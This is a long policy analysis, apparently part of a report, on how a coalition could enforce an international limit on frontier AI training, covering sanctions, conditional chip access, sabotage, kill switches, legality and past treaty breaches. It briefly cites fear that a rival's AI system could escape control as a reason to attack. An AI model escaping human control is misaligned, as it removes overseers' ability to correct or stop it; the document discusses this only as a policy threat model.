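If a state can manage without the coalition's chips, the coalition can restrict other trade. Governments have long tried to change each other's behaviour this way, and the most cited count of these attempts is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007). It scores 204 cases on two scales from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and treats a product of 9 or more as a success.

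By that measure, 34% of the cases succeeded. The rate was 51% when the sender wanted a modest policy change, but about 30% when it wanted a major change or tried to weaken the target's military. Giving up a superintelligence project would be a major change for any government that had started one.

The figure may be far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among its 115 cases. He accepted only five, about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found that in eight the target had never conceded, and classed some of the rest as ordinary trade disputes. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who helped compile the original count, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that sanctions often work together with force and deserve some of the credit when they do.

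Both counts concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed. A state that gives in to a threat never suffers the sanction, so the imposed cases include many stubborn targets. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many of the successes come at the threat stage. This is encouraging for a coalition that makes clear and credible threats before a state starts building, but it offers little help against a government that has gone ahead despite the threat.

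Sanctions do much more damage when many countries take part. *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015) compared 160 countries between 1976 and 2012. United Nations sanctions lowered annual growth in income per person by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points for ten years, which would leave an economy 21% to 30% smaller than without them. American sanctions lowered growth by 0.5 to 0.9 points for seven years, which would leave it roughly 3% to 6% smaller. Countries under sanctions often have other troubles, such as wars, so the sanctions may not have caused all of the loss.

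Losing a quarter of their country's income would frighten most governments. But in the earlier example, where the coalition punishes 30% of breaches, the penalty must be more than twice the defector's expected gain. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it military dominance or a much larger economy might accept the loss. The damage also takes years to build up, which is soon enough to matter to a small covert project that needs a decade, but not to a leading developer that expects to finish in one or two years.

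Trade restrictions also cost the countries that impose them. Crozet and Hinz (2020), in *Friendly Fire*, estimated that the sanctions and counter-sanctions that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 cost about $4 billion a month in lost exports, and that the sanctioning countries bore 45% of the loss. A break with China would cost much more. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, says decoupling would cost the American economy over $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

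### Making access conditional

Since punishment is costly and unreliable, several proposals would restrict access to chips and markets to states that follow the rule. A holdout then loses access automatically, and nobody has to organise new sanctions each time.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier training runs, and countries without the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips. Countries could apply the same principle at home by barring companies that avoid oversight from obtaining large numbers of chips. Belfield starts with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is much looser than a halt, but the mechanism would work with any ceiling.

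A certificate for chips is relatively easy to enforce because officials can check it when a factory ships its products. But a country could stay certified until it had enough chips and then leave. Small, regular shipments would help, since the country would always be waiting for the next one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended something similar for the H200, with limited numbers and each shipment used as leverage. The coalition could also cap chip production, which would leave fewer chips to smuggle or hoard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such caps alongside export controls and licensing.

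*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to trade in AI products. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, checking that each government's rules and enforcement meet a common standard. Members would then ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export AI hardware to them. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where a country that fails to supervise its airlines can lose access to foreign airports.

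Certifying governments instead of companies means international inspectors don't have to enter every laboratory. But it relies on each government to police its own companies, so it fails if the government is behind the forbidden project. The scheme also covers only civilian AI. And as companies everywhere adopt AI, nearly every import would involve some, so customs officers would need a narrow definition of which imports count or would have to block almost all trade.

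The MIRI Technical Governance Team's narrower version is an import ban on AI services from countries outside the agreement. This would stop companies there from undercutting those that obey the rule. It should work reasonably well against a company that sells access to its model over the internet and needs paying customers in the coalition. It would not stop people from downloading a model that a company gives away.

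The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to such a system. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. American partners and the chip industry objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. A coalition that ranked its members this way could expect similar objections, though a certificate that any country can earn is easier to defend than a tier assigned by the US government.

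### What could the coalition offer a small holdout?

A small country with no frontier AI companies gives up little by joining, so a modest benefit may be enough to persuade it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful AI and having wealthier members pay much of the cost of monitoring. It also proposes funding safer research jobs for former AI developers, partly so that a holdout would have to pay more to hire them.

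Shared compute is cheap. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical price in 2025, giving a country the use of 1,000 of them all year would cost about $17.5 million, or $1.75 billion a year for 100 countries. It is also safer than exporting chips, because the coalition can see what a country is doing with them and cut off access the same day if that country leaves the agreement. Holdouts will also see that they could be cut off, and some may prefer owning fewer chips to depending on a foreign government's goodwill.

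The United States already offers other countries AI technology, though not in exchange for restraint. Its AI Exports Program invites American companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and services abroad. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticizes the program for approving deals that industry would make anyway, and urges the government to use it as economic statecraft. After the administration relaxed its chip controls on the United Arab Emirates, an article in Just Security said it was unclear what the United States had received in return. A state has no reason to accept conditions on chips if it can get them without conditions.

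China is also recruiting partners. At a July 2026 conference, it secured an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. If the two powers compete, a small holdout can ask each for better terms while promising little to either, but it has no alternative partner if they lead the coalition together and make the same offer.

The coalition has strong tools against a small holdout. It can stop new chips from arriving, exclude the holdout's AI companies from most of the world's markets, and reward it for joining. Smuggling is the main weakness, especially under a low compute ceiling, because a few thousand chips would be enough for a forbidden training run, though an attempt at superintelligence with so few would be very slow.

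### When the defector can retaliate

China can answer chip controls with mineral controls. It refines about 85% of the world's rare earths and makes 90% of rare-earth permanent magnets, according to *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*, from the British defence institute RUSI. In April 2025 Beijing began restricting exports of critical minerals, and the United States responded with controls on jet engines and chip-design software, Firstpost reported. In October China announced much broader controls. These would have affected materials used in high-bandwidth memory and EUV lithography, according to Tom's Hardware, so China could have disrupted the supply chain that the United States uses against it. The two governments then agreed a truce, and China suspended the new rules for at least a year.

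The threat seems to have worked. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a vast Beijing-linked hack of American phone networks, because officials feared endangering the trade deal. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the decision to sell H200 chips to the same fear. The delay over Megaspeed may be another example.

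China has used the truce to prepare. Inside Retail reports that since October 2025 it has passed laws to punish foreign companies that move supply chains out of China, tightened its rare-earth licensing and banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The ban makes China less vulnerable to the next round of American controls, but in the meantime it slows Chinese AI, which is part of the harm those controls would cause.

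### Trade throttling

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, and under a long treaty China might never get another chance to catch up. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", a deliberate slowing of Chinese AI, so that Beijing has a reason to accept a mutual pacing deal in exchange for the United States not carrying out the threat.

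The best reason to think this could work is that refusing the deal would leave China worse off than accepting it. China might reject a treaty that froze a sixfold disadvantage in compute if it expected to narrow that gap by racing, but it might accept the same treaty if refusing meant a 12-fold gap in 2027 and perhaps a 17-fold gap in 2030.

The threat has to be conditional, however. Many American supporters of tight controls want them whether or not China agrees to anything. Anthropic has asked for both a slowdown and a ban on selling China the most advanced chips. If the controls continue after China signs, China gains nothing by signing and stays in second place. Washington would have to offer relief, perhaps by letting China buy more chips as inspectors confirm that it is complying, and accept a smaller American lead.

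*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes one way to control that relief. The United States would match the quality of the chips it exports to China's own and aim for a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one. That might suit a temporary truce, but it would still keep China in second place. A treaty meant to last would need to move towards parity, at least in the compute the rule permits.

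A confident Chinese government could also wait, because if China's chip industry grows quickly, strict controls leave it only five times behind by 2030. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. A threat to throttle is therefore most useful before the United States carries it out, because carrying it out gives Chinese firms another reason to buy Chinese chips. The past year also gives Beijing reason to doubt that Washington would persist once China stopped rare-earth shipments.

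An article from the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Chinese government would accept limits on its AI development. Others think the United States can safely be patient. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge what Beijing can do. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) agrees that a slowdown is possible, but only if Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. A large lead in compute makes it safer for the United States to offer the first concession, but it also makes China more suspicious of an agreement that would preserve that lead.

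### If the United States is the defector

Throttling relies on the United States supporting the rule. If it refused, the remaining states would have much less leverage. The Netherlands could stop selling ASML's lithography machines, and Taiwan and South Korea could withhold processors and memory. But ASML's machines contain American components, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. China could cut off rare earths, which would hurt American weapons makers as well as chip factories.

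Even if they all acted together, American companies would keep the chips they already have. Rhodium estimates that the United States will have at least six times China's compute in 2027, and those chips would last for years. An embargo could slow the growth of American compute and badly damage the world economy, while leaving enough hardware in American data centres to train thousands of models above the MIRI ceiling.

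## Can sabotage or military force stop a defector?

A defector can keep using the chips it already has after an embargo begins. If it has enough of them to finish its project, the coalition has to disable them or persuade the government to switch them off. Several proposals include disabling the chips as a last resort, mostly in the hope that the threat will be enough. But attacking another state's data centres could start a war, and most past attacks on nuclear programmes delayed them without ending them.

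### What the MIRI agreement would allow

Article XII of the MIRI agreement permits "Protective Actions" against anyone working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, including states that never signed. A member with credible evidence could use cyberattacks to sabotage the project, seize its chips or, at the extreme, use military force to disable its hardware. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

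Any force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and would have to stop once the threat ended. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A state that left the treaty could still face these actions, and would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period.

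Scher and colleagues note that treaties often leave such threats unspoken. They wrote theirs down because they think clear consequences deter better and written conditions make force harder to abuse.

The agreement is less clear about who decides that force is justified. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. But the council can order one only by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other could then attack without the council's permission, because the council reviews Protective Actions only after they begin.

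*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, would have a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto. A suspected country would therefore find it harder to block an inspection, but great powers would also find the treaty harder to accept.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

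In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that if every government expects this, each has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort.

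MAIM is designed to prevent a bid for dominance, a much narrower task than enforcing a cap on training. Companies had already trained models above the MIRI ceiling when it was proposed, and no government considered that grounds for war. A coalition that relied on MAIM alone would probably have to tolerate most breaches of a strict compute limit.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks MAIM would be "highly not crazy" if its assumptions held. One assumption is that the threat is mutual. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an online post that models attacks on computing power, argues that an American attack on Chinese AI would be enormously difficult. It considers a Chinese attack on American AI close to infeasible, because China would have more to destroy, its military would be less able to reach the targets, and it depends on the same chip supply. If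 that is right, MAIM would restrain the leading country least.

### Data centres that a rival can shut down

Plan A is meant to make an attack unnecessary by ensuring that if the deal collapses, the compute added since it began will not survive. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this: putting data centres in Mongolia and Canada, and giving the rival kill switches. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls mutually assured compute destruction a version of MAIM.

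*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains the odd choice of Mongolia for American data centres. The United States could not defend a site there against China, so its best option in a crisis would be to destroy its own chips before leaving. If the site were further from China, the two countries might fight over it, or the United States might keep it. Each side would also have an agreed reserve of older compute, sized to restore the balance that existed before the deal.

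These arrangements might well be needed. The same post cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years. It puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20%.

Kill switches would be cheaper than moving data centres abroad, but the technology isn't ready. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Scher and colleagues mention switches held by both powers, and licences that several countries must renew, as optional additions to their treaty. An advantage of licences is that a chip would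 stop when its licence expired, even though a defector could block a shutdown signal.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes putting most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation could cut off access, and states could shut the facilities down collectively or, in extreme cases, act alone. This would avoid a situation where two rivals can each shut down the other's compute, but governments would have to hand over their most valuable computers.

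In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, one critic objected that Plan A explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critic also pointed out that a government could use this ability for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might trigger the destruction of both countries' compute to get ahead.

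The reply was that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the current situation, and that the project would gladly adopt a better procedure. The missing procedure looks fixable, since the MIRI agreement already has deadlines for complaints. The danger of misuse is harder to fix. A government considering Plan A would have to accept a definite new vulnerability to its main rival in return for protection against a danger it may not believe in.

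### When would an attack be worth the risk?

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* sets out what a government would have to believe before attacking a rival's AI infrastructure: that the rival was about to build superintelligence, that the rival could and would use it to overpower others, and that retaliation would be bearable. For a government worried mainly about losing control of AI, fear that the rival's system would escape could replace the second belief. In either case, the government would also need a way to reach the rival's project.

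Suppose a coalition thinks a project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that an attack would cut that chance to 5%. If a nuclear war would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the attack is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 percentage points. If there is also a 50% chance that the intelligence is wrong and the project is harmless, the limit falls to 5 points.

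A coalition might be confident of staying under that limit against a small state with no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally, but hardly against the United States or China. The threat of force is therefore least credible against the states most likely to succeed if they defect.

Governments may also disagree about when to act. During the Cold War, radar could show each side that missiles were coming. The critic of Plan A noted that the equivalent warning for AI would be a panel of experts concluding that a project had become dangerous, and experts are notorious for disagreeing. The evidence might get slightly worse each month, with no obvious moment to risk war.

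Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this uncertainty with clearly communicated escalation ladders, so that a rival knows what response to expect at each stage, and with more transparency about data centres. They would also build AI infrastructure far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These are sensible precautions, but rivals would have to agree to show each other their most valuable facilities, and that agreement would already be a good part of a treaty.

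A compute threshold is a much clearer line. Under the earlier draft of the MIRI treaty, members would assume that any unauthorised training above its limits was meant to produce superintelligence. But those limits are far below the level of AI that would be dangerous, so training a model no more capable than those already in public use could be grounds for military action. Preventing this would depend on the requirement of proportionality, which governments would interpret for themselves.

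### How much time would it buy?

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war than an air strike, but it may stop working. A cyberattack often reveals the weakness it exploits, which the defender can then fix. The defender can also disconnect important systems from the internet and screen its staff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

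The model in *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* suggests that even extensive physical attacks would delay a determined great power by roughly one to five years. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Destroying existing computers causes little delay by itself, because so many new ones arrive each year. Reducing the supply of future chips causes more, but mainly if it happens early, when a government has the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

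The defending government can also respond by taking over its country's surviving compute and giving nearly all of it to the leading company. In the model, this cancels most of the delay from some large attacks. After a weaker attack, the leading company could even end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

These estimates assume that the defender can keep buying or making chips and that AI soon speeds up its own development. A coalition that included the United States and China could do better against a smaller defector, because it could stop the defector from replacing lost chips. The estimates therefore weaken the case for MAIM, which sets the great powers against each other, more than the case for a treaty that the great powers enforce together.

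An attack also has to come before the dangerous model exists, or at least before its developers have copied it. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model's parameters stored elsewhere, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An attack can't remove what researchers have learned either. A defector that expects an attack to delay it by two years but not stop it still has much of its original reason to break the rule.

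Delay could still be valuable if governments used it to make AI safer or to negotiate, but an attack would make both harder. The target would have strong reasons to work in secret, rush once it recovered, and cut back on safety checks.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Nuclear programmes are the closest test because, like AI development, they depend on expensive equipment that takes years to replace. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons.

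*Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack on Osirak had mixed effects. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years after the attack Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspectors who followed it ended the programme.

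Syria is a stronger case for using force. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. Syria relied on North Korean help for a single plant that it could not easily replace, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and oil money. A small AI holdout that depended on smuggled chips might resemble Syria, but the United States and China would be far better able to rebuild than Iraq was.

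Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, is the best-known case of sabotage without bombs. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. The usual estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000. But Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposedly destroying centrifuges, and that the attack probably made Iran more careful about security. Stuxnet did avoid an open war, which is the main argument for trying sabotage first.

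In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The two countries began a second, longer campaign only about eight months after the first. Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), a report from Russian state media, gives the start date as 28 February 2026.

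The physical damage to Iran's nuclear sites seems to have lasted. In late October, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council that there was no evidence of Iran repairing them, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

But Iran had also accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to bomb grade. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. The IAEA thinks the uranium is still at the nuclear sites, but it can't check because its inspectors have had no access to the bombed facilities. In a confidential report in June, the agency said it had no information on the stockpile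 (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Iran had not told the agency what happened to the material (Murphy, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, 2026).

In 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing UN weapons inspectors, who left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. A coalition that attacked an AI project could likewise lose its inspectors and informants just when the defector had most reason to hide. Copied model parameters would be much harder to find than uranium, since anyone can store them on ordinary drives or send them abroad.

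Under its 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That delay was no longer than the one the Pentagon estimated for the 2025 strikes, but the agreement also put inspectors in place to give warning. It proved fragile, however, as the United States left in 2018 and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

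These cases show no consistent effect on resolve. Iraq became more determined, Syria apparently gave up, and Iran's intentions after the strikes are unclear. There are too few attacks to calculate a success rate, and the record omits any government that avoided a nuclear programme because it feared an attack. The evidence supports only the claim that force can delay a project that depends on a few irreplaceable facilities, and that it works best when inspectors can return afterwards.

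### Would an attack be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council under Chapter VII to maintain or restore international peace, and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI agreement relies on Article 51, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act before superintelligence exists.

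Using force to stop a training run stretches the usual understanding of self-defence. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional test, from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, is that the need must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. A training run isn't an armed attack, and any harm it causes could be years away. Supporters could answer that by the time a superintelligence attacked, nobody would be able to defend themselves. This is a serious reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already allows a strike on a training run.

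Israel made a comparable argument after destroying Osirak, saying that it could not wait for Iraq to have a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter but imposed no sanctions on Israel. The law did not prevent the attack, but a coalition that asks others to obey a treaty has more to lose from breaking the Charter than a state acting alone.

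A new treaty could solve only part of this problem. Its members might agree in advance to certain actions on their own territory, such as using a kill switch, but they could not consent on behalf of a holdout. Article 103 also gives the UN Charter priority over any conflicting treaty.

The most secure legal route to using force is a Security Council resolution, which needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China led the coalition together, they might get a resolution against a small holdout, provided none of the other three vetoed it. Neither could get one against the other, because the target would veto it.

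## How were breaches of earlier global rules handled?

There is no global rule on AI development, but states have broken, left or refused to join other global rules, and other governments have sometimes made them stop. Four of those rules cover ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and whaling. A coalition planning a rule on AI would want to know what each state gained from its breach, how others found out, who acted and what happened next.

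### The Montreal Protocol and CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Members also banned trade in those chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose more suppliers and customers as more countries joined. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to enforce the ban. Without it, factories could have moved outside the treaty and exported to its members. Richer members also paid developing countries' extra costs of complying through a fund. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

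The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam, from 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak it, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster once production stopped. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

Researchers traced the CFC-11 emissions without entering a factory. NOAA, the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, explains in its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) that two separate networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites. Changes in its concentration show roughly how much the whole world is emitting. To find the source, researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan that sometimes receive polluted air from China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions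 of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how they simulated the weather to follow that air back, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions of an ingredient of CFC-11 and of a chemical that factories usually make alongside CFC-11 changed in a similar way, which suggests new production and not just leaks from old equipment.

The table gives average emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

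| Period | Whole world | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | about 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Estimates of global CFC-11 emissions could be off by about 10,000 tonnes a year either way, but much of that error is the same every year, so the changes between years are more reliable than the totals. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimate that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. The fall came before the pandemic, and they think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it.

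Those who broke the ban on CFC-11 had little to gain. The chemical probably went into foam for buildings and appliances, according to *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* by the American environmental group NRDC. Manufacturers could make that foam legally with other chemicals at a somewhat higher cost. The Chinese government had no strategic reason to protect the violators. It began inspections in late 2018, before researchers had published the evidence pointing to eastern China, and other countries didn't have to impose any penalty.

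The success was incomplete. China's inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production compared with the emissions. Eastern China accounts for about 60% of the later fall in emissions, and nobody has located the source of the rest because the monitoring network has gaps. The breach went on for about five years before anyone announced it. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. Montzka and colleagues calculate that the episode will add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, provided the illegal production has ended.

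### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members from building nuclear weapons. Those members accept IAEA inspections and may develop civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

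The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both took steps towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under pressure from the United States. Both depended on American protection, which was partly a substitute for having their own bomb, and they could have lost it by continuing.

North Korea had no such substitute, and its government saw a bomb as a way to survive. It joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors compared samples from its nuclear complex with its official declaration and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They asked to see two waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing the complex, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in return.

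Instead, the two governments made a deal in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed about eight years later, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors had found evidence of North Korea's cheating 14 years before its first nuclear test. North Korea feared being without a bomb more than any penalty that other countries were willing to impose. After the test, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and by 2017 it had banned most of the country's main exports and limited its oil imports. China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner, enforced the sanctions unevenly because it didn't want its neighbour to collapse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel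 that monitored the sanctions. Outside experts estimate that North Korea now has around 50 warheads.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Israel has never confirmed that it has any, and the United States has mostly accepted its silence. After India tested a device in 1974, exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions on them but lifted most of these in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the United States urged the exporters' group to exempt India from its restrictions, and the group did so.

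A coalition might also forgive an AI defector that succeeds. Once a state has what the rule was meant to deny it, punishment comes too late to prevent the breach, and other governments may gain more from good relations with that state. But a state that expects to be forgiven has less reason to comply. Successful defectors do sometimes give up what they gained. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after its government decided that the threats it had built them for were fading.

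### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not set up a body to inspect members. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and the country had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but after signing the Biological Weapons Convention it secretly expanded its programme, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of them believed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have corrected. Supporters of an AI halt hope that fear of losing control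 will persuade governments to hold back, but the same fear persuaded only the United States to give up biological weapons.

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention but couldn't prove it. After the first senior scientist from the programme defected in 1989, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

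The Soviet programme is evidence against relying on whistleblowers. It had many times more people than the 500 in the earlier whistleblowing example, yet no senior insider exposed it for about 15 years. In a closed state that watches its scientists and controls their travel, each person's chance of reporting must be far below the 1% a year assumed in that example.

Members later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for screening synthetic DNA orders, but that governments will probably struggle to agree on expanded duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has had inspectors since it took effect in 1997, and Al Ramiah and colleagues use it as one model for a system of compute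 limits. The failed biological weapons talks are a reason to agree on AI inspections before the rule takes effect, because members may never agree to add them later.

### Secret and open whaling

The International Whaling Commission began setting catch limits in the late 1940s. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers to reconstruct what Soviet fleets caught under those limits. They estimate that the fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721.

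The Soviet Union as a whole gained little from its illegal whaling. Its planners set high production targets regardless of how many whales were left, and the people running the fleets had to meet them. A ministry or company might similarly break an AI rule to meet its own goals, even when its country would be better off obeying.

Other countries had many clues that the Soviet Union was cheating. Humpback populations near Australia and New Zealand collapsed. Soviet ships returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but said they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. The Soviet fleet kept growing while its legal catch shrank. Many delegates suspected cheating, but none formally accused the Soviet Union. Norway feared that it would walk out, and the commission had no procedure for one member to report another's violations.

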